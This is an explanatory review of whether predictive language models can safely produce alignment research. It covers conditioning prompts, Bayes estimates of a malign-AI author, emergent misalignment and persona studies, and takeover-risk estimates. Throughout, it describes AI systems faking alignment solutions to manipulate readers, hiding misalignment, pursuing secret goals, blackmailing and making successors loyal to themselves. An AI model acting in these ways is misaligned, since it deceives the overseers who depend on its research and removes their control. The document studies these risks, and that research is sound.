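International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The company published the results it considered significant enough in 372 groups of related papers, or roughly one group for every 11 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so the model was not searching through every possible proof, and the project's scale came mainly from the number of problems.

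This strategy suits mathematics because solving whichever important problems are within reach is valuable. Alignment, however, may depend on a few particular problems. If an AI solves 9% of alignment problems but not the one a safety argument depends on, the argument still fails.

Verification of these manuscripts is far from complete. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 make up about 2% of the collection, but the share with mistakes could be much higher, because independent mathematicians have not checked many of the results. Lean has checked many of the proofs, and OpenAI says the rest may contain errors. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed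 the findings.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which summarises an article from The Conversation, reports that a senior mathematician looked up a problem he had long found interesting. He said he would have rejected the manuscript immediately if he had been reviewing it for a journal.

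OpenAI's most famous result, a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, has the same difficulty. It addresses whether the equations can break down, a question that carries a $1 million prize. Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, but they told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they had learned very little from it so far. One of them thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

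The Navier–Stokes proof is impressive but poor evidence of superhuman insight. Mathematicians had expected this to be the next major prize problem to be solved, and several were already close to solving it. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. They also claimed that OpenAI had spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI says the model took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If the cost and times are right, OpenAI must have run an enormous amount of work in parallel, so volume and speed could account for much of the result.

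### Who writes the question

All these mathematical successes began with a question that people had already stated precisely. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that Lean could confirm the proofs but not that each formal statement matched the original problem. A mathematician still had to check the match and judge whether the result mattered. Bloom checked the match for the conjectures in his own set that a computer had translated into Lean.

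Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures how well AI solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder for him than proving it. The dispute about the mouse is still at the stage of finding the problem, because researchers have not yet agreed on which definition to prove theorems about.

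## The risk in asking a predictor for superhuman research

By October 2026, anyone who came across a surprising new proof of an old Erdős conjecture had good reason to suspect that an AI had found it. A model that predicts text from that month well should also predict that an AI was responsible. If people ask such a model for alignment research that humans are unlikely to produce, it may predict that the author is an AI and imitate one. Some AIs might be malign, meaning that their aims conflict with ours and they would write to manipulate the reader. A request for brilliant research could therefore produce an imitation of a malign AI's deceptive writing.

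### Why better work suggests an AI author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* explains the idea with chess. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. A good predictor would therefore attribute the same moves to people in 1990 and to a computer in 2022.

According to the paper, this effect is likely to grow for two reasons. AI systems are writing more of the internet, so any given article is more likely to be theirs. They are also getting better, so high quality is stronger evidence that an AI wrote the article.

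Hubinger and colleagues saw a small example of a model attributing text to an AI when they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI". It wrote an article about jobs and misuse, and ended by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author directly after the heading, it answered "Sophia", so writing the article may have changed the model's guess. OpenAI's later training may also have made the model too ready to call itself an AI. The article was bland, so the example doesn't show that excellence suggests an AI author. In conceptual research, AI authorship may still suggest a worse paper, since human reviewers rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. But the change that happened in chess is already under way in mathematics.

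Suppose someone asks a predictor for a full solution to alignment, published a year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that soon. A malign superintelligence is also unlikely to exist by then and publish a fake solution, but the predictor has to continue with whichever unlikely explanation best fits the request. Many malign AIs might have no interest in fooling people who use predictors, but the risk exists if some would and the predictor's training gives it some reason to expect this.

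A predictor might start imitating malign superintelligences before anyone has built one, because its training data need not contain any text by one. People can already imagine what such an AI would be like, and a model can learn this from their writing.

The predictor can be dangerous here without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting this person's research would be very unwise, even though they are no cleverer than other researchers, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat.

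Reviewers would probably spot a crude imitation easily, so the danger depends on how good they are. In the earlier example of 100,000 proposals, the flaws were honest mistakes, and reviewers still passed 5% of the unsound proposals. An author who wants a flawed plan to succeed will look for the kind of flaw that reviewers miss.

### How unlikely a safe request can be

Let $m$ be the probability, before the predictor sees the request, that a malign AI exists and can fake the requested text. Let $h$ be the probability that people would produce the text if there were no such AI. Assume for now that the AI would certainly fake it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI wrote the text is

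$$P(\text{malign AI} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)h}$$

If $m$ is 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Chance that people would write the text | Chance that the malign AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The AI has the same low prior probability in every row. The AI goes from a remote possibility to a near certainty because people become much less likely to write the text. Once people are less likely to write the text than the AI is to exist, the AI is the better explanation. The prior therefore determines how unlikely people can be to write the requested text before the predictor will probably imitate the AI, and requests near that threshold are already risky.

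A more careful prompt doesn't remove this floor. Most documents that claim to solve alignment come from people who are mistaken or joking, which is one reason the bare "full solution" title produced a harmless essay. To exclude such authors, a user could describe a textbook that stays online for days, with news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements from specialists. These details make a joke or mistake much less likely, but they also describe a scene that is less likely in a world without a powerful AI, and a superintelligence could arrange all of it. The more a user does to exclude bad human research, the closer they may get to the floor.

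The assumption that the AI would certainly fake the text is too strong for most requests. If it would fake this text only 1% of the time, the floor falls to 1 in a million, and the chance in the last row falls from 99% to 50%. The predictions may also reflect a less alarming explanation for unusually good work, such as a world in which alignment research is further along than in ours. Hubinger and colleagues note that this would limit how strange the predictions become.

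$m$ is the predictor's estimate, not the user's, and nobody knows its value for any real model. A predictor might assign a high probability to the existence of a malign AI just because it is uncertain what other companies have built. The floor also rises as AI improves. If $m$ is 1 in 100, even a request that people would satisfy one time in 100 has about a 50% chance of producing an imitation of the malign AI.

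### Safe only where the world was already safe

Suppose a predictor assigns a 60% chance to people solving alignment by 2040, and a 10% chance to a malign AI taking over first and publishing a fake solution. A user who asks for the 2040 solution then has a 14% chance of getting the fake. If the 60% and 10% are swapped, that chance rises to 86%. The method therefore works well only when people would probably have solved alignment without it. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues say that conditioning a predictor does nothing to reduce the overall risk from AI unless someone finds a way round the problem.

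A prompt can reduce this risk by describing a world in which nobody builds a powerful AI for a long time. It might mention a disaster that destroys the factories that make advanced chips, or a nuclear war after which enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work for decades. Suppose the predictor gives such a war a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the survivors a 1 in 5 chance of solving alignment, so that the whole story has a probability of 1 in 5,000. If $m$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the solution is a fake is about a third, which is terrible but much better than 99%.

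This depends on the predictor treating the war as a realistic possibility. If it models international politics extremely well and assigns the war a one-in-a-million chance, then a malign AI that fakes the reports of war is again the more likely explanation. The prompt also can't rule out an AI that already exists when the story begins.

John Wentworth described the difficulty when McKenzie interviewed him in 2022. Ideally, we would put real researchers in a world where an AI takeover is much less likely and let them continue their work. That is a counterfactual, because we would stipulate that there is no takeover. A predictor only gives us a conditional, in which we supply evidence and it infers what probably caused that evidence. If someone asks for the post that Paul Christiano will publish in 2040, a very accurate predictor might output one written by the AI that has replaced him.

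*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that conditioning can still be far better than not using the predictor when a malign superintelligence probably doesn't exist yet. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that one already exists, and a 10% chance that people will solve alignment if it doesn't. Without the predictor, the chance of success is 9.5%. If the prompt can rule out AIs that people might build later, a solution from the predictor has a 66% chance of being human work. There is a 34% chance that it is a fake, which would be worse than no answer because it would be designed to mislead.

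The paper discusses several other remedies:

- Developers could train a predictor only on old text, from a time when a malign superintelligence was much less likely to exist. They would lose the recent data, and alignment is a young field.
- They could remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. Some would probably get through, and a malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wants.
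- A user could describe a world in which every company builds AI by a safer method, so that any AI author is probably aligned. But the user has to know which method is safer. If the predictor has good reason to think the method doesn't work, reports of its success will look like mistakes or manipulation.
- The user could accept only proofs that a computer can check. This helps in mathematics, but nobody knows how to state most of alignment research in that form, and a person who reads the output might still be manipulated.

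Training on old text seems the most promising of these in principle, because it lowers $m$ itself. The last option would exclude most of the conceptual work that people might want superhuman help with.

### Measuring the request in bits

Wentworth measures how much a request demands by the number of times one has to double the original chance of success to reach certainty. He calls each doubling a bit of optimisation. For a starting probability $p$, the number of bits is

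$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

Raising the chance of solving alignment from 50% to certainty takes 1 bit of optimisation, and raising it from one in a million to certainty takes about 20. Wentworth thinks methods that apply a lot of optimisation tend to fail in subtle ways, and he doesn't limit this claim to predictors.

In the calculation with the malign AI, setting $m$ at 1 in 10,000 puts the floor at about 13 bits. Each extra bit in the request halves the chance that people would write the text, which doubles the odds that the AI wrote it. A 10-bit request is still fairly likely to get human work, but a 20-bit request almost certainly won't.

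Ordinary alignment research reduces the number of bits needed to request a solution. If it raises the chance of a human solution from one in a million to one in 1,000, the request takes 10 bits instead of 20, and the chance of a fake falls from 99% to 9%. Wentworth prefers to close the gap this way because people can examine the reasoning behind their own ideas. But if the field is as confused as he believes, nobody can say whether the real request takes 5 bits or 50.

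### Asking for less

The strictest advice for avoiding this risk is never to ask a predictor for anything better than people would probably write. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts can raise the limit from what a typical person would do to the max-human level, beyond which there is no human author to predict.

They also advise users never to ask for more than the predictor can deliver. A user could order prompts from least to most demanding, measure the quality of the research each one produces, and stop when the quality stops improving. If a model can only write a decent workshop paper, asking it for a masterpiece may still produce its best workshop paper, but with a greater risk that the model is imitating an AI. By this rule, nobody should use the "full solution" prompt until a model can write a full solution.

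This advice is sensible for research on deceptive language models, where a user can test each proposed training method and see when the results stop improving. It is much harder to follow when the task is to define a goal. A user who can't tell a good definition from a bad one also can't tell when the predictor has stopped improving, and might mistake more persuasive writing for a better definition.

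Asking for the best way to use a predictor is also a smaller request than asking for a solution to alignment, because people are more likely to make progress on it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that question as a better starting point. The answer might be that no safe way exists, which would disappoint a company that had used up its lead over competitors building the predictor.

### Do real models infer the author?

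The argument so far assumes that a model behaves as if it were working out who wrote the text. When a reader questioned this, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues replied that they did not expect to find anything like explicit Bayesian inference inside a model. They meant the inference as a way of thinking about what a good predictor does, so the argument depends on how models behave.

Chess offers some of the cleanest evidence. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examines a model trained only to predict the next character in game records, without the players' ratings. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, much better than the same kind of classifier using an untrained model's activations. The information about skill was clearest in the last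 layer, which fits the idea that the model uses its estimate of a player's skill to predict moves, though the classifier alone doesn't prove this.

A model can also play worse than it is able to. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model that receives a player's rating and predicts that player's move, mistakes included. The paper examines positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. At every rating, classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, from the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy. Retraining only the final layer raised the model's rate of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%.

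So predicting a weak author is not evidence that the model is weak, which makes the risky requests tempting. But Maia-2 is given the rating rather than having to infer it, and all the authors it predicts are human. The experiment provides no evidence about what happens when the user asks for more than any human author could do.

The model might simply fail. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) reports tests of small models that learn to predict an agent's actions from the total reward the agent goes on to receive. The researchers then asked the models for a reward that did not appear in the training data. In an easy maze, one model reached the goal, but only because it ignored the requested reward and took the usual actions until it reached a familiar situation. Another model failed completely, and the first also failed in a harder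 maze. Neither could represent a cleverer agent that would earn the reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about superintelligence, so these results are only weak evidence that it would fail too.

Some critics make a similar point about language models. No superintelligence wrote any of their training data, so a model that guesses what one would write may produce incoherent text that only sounds clever. That seems likely for today's models when the request is far beyond them. The argument is less reassuring when the request is only slightly beyond human work, and it becomes less reliable as models improve.

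A model can also outperform its human sources without imitating a better author. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. It did so when they lowered the temperature, which made it choose the move it rated most likely more often. If players make different mistakes but usually agree on the good move, consistently choosing the most popular move can produce better play than any one player's.

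Taking a predictor's most likely text is an exception to the claim that getting more from a predictor always means asking for something less likely. It might produce slightly better-than-human research without an AI author, because it removes mistakes that vary from person to person. But it would keep mistakes that the whole field shares. If every researcher defines a mouse's goal wrongly in the same way, the most likely text will too.

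### What a model infers from bad behaviour

The best evidence that language models infer a kind of author comes from experiments in which a fault trained in one narrow area spreads to others. For example, after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the models sometimes expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes this effect to the sort of character who would write such code. A malicious character would write it, so training on it makes a malicious character more likely everywhere.

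In another example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. In a variation of the insecure-code experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the user explicitly asked for insecure code. The model did not become broadly misaligned. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because only what the code implied about its author had changed.

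*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies internal features of a model that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features back to web pages in a training set and found many stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. However, human-written text on the relevant themes was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses or phrasing typical of a model also played an important part.

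Other results fit the idea of a single inferred character less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model in six ways, for example on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Some of the harmful models this produced described themselves as misaligned, and others as aligned. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a villainous character might lie about itself, but it makes the explanation harder to test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the training also damages the model's general ability to keep characters distinct. If so, some of the bad behaviour comes from that damage rather than from any character.

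These studies make it fairly plausible that language models draw broad conclusions about an author from narrow evidence. But the studies use bad behaviour as that evidence, while Hubinger and colleagues' argument is about high quality. A direct test would ask for increasingly good research and check each time whether the model's predicted author changes from a person to an AI. Until someone does this with capable models, the crucial step in the argument rests mainly on the analogy with chess.

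### Whether training text makes an AI author malign

Even if a predictor infers that the author is an AI, it might infer a harmless one. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested how much this depends on training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers or to the assistant itself.

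| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices on the main questions | On questions with no matching added documents |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. Those about aligned AIs had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while those about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not. After the usual later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues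 suggest that further training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already been trained on many examples of it.

In the Bayes calculation, text about aligned AIs would reduce $m$ by making more of the possible AI authors harmless. This looks more practical than inventing a nuclear war. But the models were small, and choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question is much easier than writing honest research that no human can check. It is also unclear whether a model's expectations about an ordinary AI assistant carry over to a superintelligence.

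Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same worry about text that predicts misaligned AI, and suggests filtering it out or suppressing its effect. That would be a problem for a model meant to do alignment research, because much of the alignment literature is about how AI systems might be misaligned. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, and adding them also lets the model keep the knowledge it needs.

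### Whether today's assistants are still predictors

The argument about authors applies directly to today's assistants only if they are still predictors after their later training. In one version of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an answer $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

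$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence. An ideal model trained this way is still a predictor, but it predicts a world in which highly rewarded answers are more common. Training can therefore condition the model on something unlikely even if nobody writes an ambitious prompt. If the original model would succeed at a task once in a million attempts and developers train it to succeed almost every time, they have applied about 20 bits of optimisation.

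Real training may not reach this ideal result, and developers can weaken the penalty or leave it out. Marks and colleagues conclude that the view that all fine-tuning amounts to conditioning seems somewhat too strong, but they find a lot of prediction left in current assistants. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Its later training probably never rewarded that goal, but the goal is common in writing about AI takeover.

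Their best evidence for the opposing view comes from a coin-toss test. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will toss a coin, then ask it to solve a probability puzzle if the coin lands heads or to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the original pre-trained model usually gave each outcome about the same chance, as a good predictor should. The assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about something outside its control.

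So current assistants are probably best described as predictors with significant additions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how long this description will hold. They did not notice their account becoming less useful in 2025, although developers did much more of the later training that year. One commenter on *the persona selection model* expects more reinforcement learning to distort the assistant's existing character instead of selecting a new one. If that is right, the danger comes from what the character becomes, and we will not find it by asking who most likely wrote a text.

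In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025), Hubinger updated the malign-author argument for this kind of training. He imagines four characters that training might select. Two are fictional AIs of less than human ability, and two are the model's best guesses at how real superintelligences would behave, with one aligned and one misaligned character in each pair. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training for good results doesn't favour the superintelligent characters. As the model improves, they score better and training starts to select them. He thinks the misaligned characters seen so far, such as those that resort to blackmail, mostly come from fiction and are easy to recognise. A misaligned superintelligent character could be much better at hiding its misalignment.

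His argument doesn't show that the misaligned superintelligence would beat the aligned one, since both could do the task. Which one wins would depend partly on the training text, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and partly on whether the rewards accidentally favour dishonest behaviour.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models have remained predictors. In 2024 he also gave a 10–15% chance of catastrophe from later training that selects a misaligned character. He gave 20–25% to the danger he still considers the most concerning, which is that long training on tasks such as running a business, where gaining money and influence helps, turns models into agents with goals of their own. Such an agent would no longer be predicting an author, so a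 user who asked it for an ordinary human paper could not rely on getting a human author's honest work. Limiting requests to human-level research would then offer much less protection.

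## What human-level predictions are worth under each answer

A developer can get an enormous amount of research out of a predictor without asking for anything better than people could write. The prompt can describe researchers who have far more time than the real field has, or the developer can ask for many separate pieces of ordinary work. Both methods add researcher hours, and how much those hours help depends on what alignment research lacks.

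### Two thousand years without machine learning

The most ambitious plan of this kind is Adam Jermyn's "Patient Research", from *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). His prompt describes a history in which humanity bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000. Any chip with more than 10,000 transistors becomes a controlled substance, and governments spend 2% of the world's output on alignment. This continues until the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook on how to align a superhuman AI, with proofs. Over the next century, other people build machines to check the proofs, and independent researchers read the book and agree with it. The prompt stops where the textbook begins, and the predictor has to write the textbook.

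Even a field as small as today's, with about 600 people, would do 1.2 million person-years of work over that period, all of it by ordinary humans.

Jermyn admits that this history is improbable. He specifies it in such detail because nobody knows how to describe a more likely world that solves alignment. He also worries that 2,000 years might be too short. If so, the most likely history that fits the prompt could be one where somebody secretly built an AI or the researchers were confused. He therefore suggests sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and checking their proofs on our own machines.

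The deeper difficulty is that a predictor bases its output on the most likely world that fits the prompt, which may not be the safe world the user had in mind. A present-day model has plenty of evidence that no such ban began in 2000, so it might treat the prompt as science fiction. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, it might also treat the text as a prompt written for a model, and continue with whatever the prompt's writer would probably add.

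One commenter on Jermyn's post feared a worse explanation, in which a deceptive AI took over a few years ago and has been staging a strange history so that people will copy its textbook. Another asked why that was more likely than people doing something strange. For example, a powerful religion that distrusts computers might keep such a ban going.

The answer depends heavily on how stable people's institutions are. If the ban had a 90% chance of surviving each century, it would have about a 12% chance of lasting 20 centuries. At 50% per century, that chance would fall to about one in a million, which is much lower than the 1 in 10,000 chance of a malign AI assumed in the earlier examples. The predictor also has to explain how the ban began, which makes a history with a lasting ban less likely in both cases.

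Another commenter doubted that a real model would simulate the 2,000 years, since AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A predictor could skip most of that simulation, but it would still have to work out what the textbook contains. A model that can't do the necessary reasoning will write something that only looks like a textbook from the year 4000.

If a model were trained only on text from before 2000, nothing in its training data would contradict the story. Researchers have already built models with much earlier cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two of the larger projects: Ranke-4B (4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946) and TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters, 54 billion tokens from before 1913). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to see whether later knowledge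 has leaked in. As hoped, the models predicted text about events after their cutoffs less well. But a model with a 1913 cutoff contains nothing about computers, and a 2000 cutoff would still exclude almost everything written about alignment.

It is much cheaper to tell a modern model to pretend that its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for this. But the model still contains the later information, which could affect its guess about who wrote the text.

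Wentworth's ideal avoids this problem because it involves no guessing about authors. He would put alignment researchers in a stable environment and run a simulation of them very fast. A true simulation works forwards from the researchers as they are now, so it doesn't need to infer a cause for their good work or their quiet surroundings, however long the quiet lasts. Wentworth doesn't think we could get this by scaling up generative models, because a predictor would treat the quiet surroundings as evidence about the rest of the world.

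### Why long chains of work are risky to request

A more modest approach is to prompt the model for what alignment researchers will have posted on their main online forum five years from now. The user doesn't have to invent a ban or a strange history. If the work can be divided up, the user can also write in the prompts for different runs that researchers concentrated on different problems, which would be fairly unremarkable.

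Some lines of work in the earlier toy model took 25 years however many people joined in. But asking for 25 years is much riskier, because the people in the predicted world have longer to build a malign AI. If they have a 3% chance of building one each year, the chance that one exists is 14% after five years, 37% after 15 and 53% after 25. Including a report in the prompt that the United States had banned exports of its AI chip designs could gain a little time, since the ban would delay dangerous AI while other factories opened. The prompt would have to make AI less likely before describing any stranger changes in society, or the predictor might attribute those changes to an AI.

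The user could instead try to build a long project out of short runs. The first run predicts five years of research. The second prompt presents that research as if it already existed today and asks for the next five years, and so on. But decades of research do not normally appear overnight. Suppose there was only a 1 in 100 chance that people would already have produced the first five years of results, and each further five years divides the chance by another 100. With a malign AI at 1 in 10,000, the risks are:

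| Batches of earlier research in the prompt | Chance that people would have produced them by now | Chance that a malign AI wrote the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Hubinger and colleagues note that the predictor would eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictor wrote the earlier batches. This is not very reassuring, since it might infer that a misaligned predictor wrote them. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Lucassen and colleagues list joining runs together without too much risk as an open problem.

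People can carry some of the progress from one run to the next by reading the first answer and asking a better second question, without pretending that the first answer already existed. This works well if they learned that one of three approaches is hopeless, but not if the next step requires the predicted researchers to build on a 400-page theory.

Another problem is that the researchers in the predicted world may also use predictors. A predictor then has to predict predictions, possibly including its own, and might choose one that comes true because people act on it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a forecast that a stock will fall, which makes people sell it. A forecast that the field will settle on one definition of a goal could likewise persuade researchers to adopt that definition, whether or not it is good. The user could specify that nobody consults a predictor, but people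 would be unlikely to leave such a useful tool unused, so the prompt becomes suspicious again.

### Many short runs at once

Because long runs are risky, Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many short ones, each with a fairly likely prompt, which can greatly raise the chance of getting human work. Suppose a solution has two independent parts, and people have a 1 in 100 chance of finding each. The chance that people find both is 1 in 10,000. If the chance that a malign AI wrote the answer is also 1 in 10,000, a single request for both parts has only a 50% chance of returning human work. If the parts are requested separately, each request has a 99% chance of returning human work, and there is a 98% chance that both do.

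The two requests can be separate only if the second can be made without the answer to the first. Research on deceptive language models often works this way, since one team can study deception in house sales while another studies it in negotiations. Developing a theory of goals might require answering one question before asking the next.

Each additional run also adds risk. If every run has an independent probability $p$ of producing malign output, the chance that at least one of $N$ runs does so is

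$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a malign output, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 1,000 runs and about 63% over 10,000. So a risk that looks negligible for one paper becomes serious at the volume of research that makes automation attractive.

The result is different if the runs share the same risk. The predictor's training data may already determine whether it predicts a malign AI, even though its users don't know whether it does. Then either every run is malign or none is. If users think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every run is malign, 10,000 runs are as safe as one.

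Lucassen and colleagues expect this correlation to be substantial, because people are much less certain about what the predictor expects than the predictor is about the world. They add that a malign AI could reduce the correlation by keeping signs of itself off the internet. On average, the predictor would assign the AI the same probability as before, but with less certainty, so some runs would be malign and others would not, giving the AI many more chances to fool someone.

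Correlation also makes Jermyn's comparison of textbooks useless in the bad case, because textbooks that all come from the same malign AI can all agree. If the risks are independent, a majority vote might identify the one that differs from the rest, as long as reading it harms no one.

Sampling many modest runs and keeping the best one also carries the danger of an ambitious prompt. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a real human solution and a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a convincing fake. In 10,000 runs, we should expect ten real solutions and one fake, so a reader who picks one of the 11 has a 9% chance of picking the fake. A prompt that specified a successful solution would carry the same 9% risk. If human solutions were 100 times rarer, the risk would be 91%. Choosing a draft because it seems to solve the problem is a form of conditioning, done by the reader rather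 than through the prompt. Unlike with an ambitious prompt, though, the reader can see how rare apparent solutions are and can stop.

### When predicting the work is better than doing it

Since all these methods carry some risk, a team might do better to carry out a research plan itself. Lucassen and colleagues compare the two options. Let $n$ be the probability the predictor gives to a world without a malign AI before it sees the prompt, and let $c$ be the chance that the plan would succeed if people carried it out. If a malign AI would always fake success, the chance that a predicted success is real is

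$$\frac{nc}{nc+1-n}$$

The comparison assumes that no malign AI exists in the real world and that people can use any real solution they receive. Prediction is then the better choice whenever

$$c < 2-\frac{1}{n}$$

If $n$ is 0.95, prediction is worthwhile for any plan with less than about a 95% chance of success. If $n$ is 0.6, the plan's chance must be below a third, and if $n$ is 0.5 or less, prediction is never better. A predictor is therefore most valuable while it still assigns a low probability to a malign AI, and it could lose this value quite quickly as AI improves.

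Prediction also has an easier goal than real research, because the researchers in the predicted world only have to write the solution down. Their work is just as useful to us if they finish it after their civilisation has collapsed and never build anything.

### Four things alignment might lack

| What alignment lacks | What a human-level predictor is worth | Whether a superhuman request could justify its risk |
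|---|---|---|
| Researcher hours | A great deal, especially if the work can be divided | No, because safer requests can supply the same work |
| Insight that a few people could have | A great deal if it predicts those people well, but little if it predicts typical researchers | No, although asking for a very rare human success can be almost as risky |
| Insight beyond any human | Little directly, though it might find a safer way to get superhuman work or show that people should stop | Only if an AI author would probably be aligned and there is no better option in time |
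| Reliable judgement | Little if it writes more papers, more if it finds mistakes and helps to test reviewers | No, because readers could not tell a solution from a fake |

Lucassen and colleagues give a toy example in which the current plan would solve alignment in 35 years on average, while advanced AI arrives in 25. Each date has a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first about 8% of the time. If human-level predictions saved ten years, the chance would rise to 50%, or to 45% with a 10% risk of fatal malign output. Asking for superhuman predictions might save another ten years and raise the chance to 92%, but a 91% risk of such output would bring it back down to about 8%.

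The requests don't have to describe unusual researchers. A predictor could imitate one real person who has slept well and is in a good mood, and repeatedly produce the work that person does on their best days. For experiments on deception, this might be nearly as useful as a much cleverer researcher.

The ten years could be hard to save in practice, because the same model could also speed up work on making AI more capable. Rival companies would soon have their own predictors and could use dangerous prompts even if the first company never did.

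**Insight that a few people could have.** A commenter on *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* argues that roughly human-level AI will not contribute much to alignment because humans at that level don't. This is a reasonable objection to predicting the typical researcher, but it is much less convincing if a few people do contribute and the predictor can learn to imitate one of them.

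If the person hasn't appeared yet, a long simulation like Patient Research could in principle produce new generations with different ideas. But no existing text shows how those people think, so the predictor would have to generate the rare ability itself instead of copying it, as intended.

In either case, people don't need superhuman work, but the text they request may still be very improbable. Asking for what a particular researcher would write about goals is fairly safe, but asking for the paper in which that researcher solves the problem next year could be as dangerous as asking for a superintelligence's paper, because the risk depends on how improbable the text is. Lucassen and colleagues recommend using the broadest condition that would be good enough. For example, a user should ask for any satisfactory definition of a goal rather than one that uses a particular theory and wins a prize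 in March. Each unnecessary detail makes it less likely that a human wrote the text, without improving the research.

If alignment requires **insight beyond any human**, human-level research cannot supply it. Such research would then be useful mainly for finding an approach that does not need that insight, which is the subject of the next part.

**Reliable judgement.** More papers could worsen a shortage of judgement, as in the earlier example, where reviewers accepted thousands of unsound proposals. A predictor also provides only text. Lucassen and colleagues point out that people can't extract a policy victory or a great researcher's unwritten skill from a predicted world, though they might learn something from a very long interview with that researcher.

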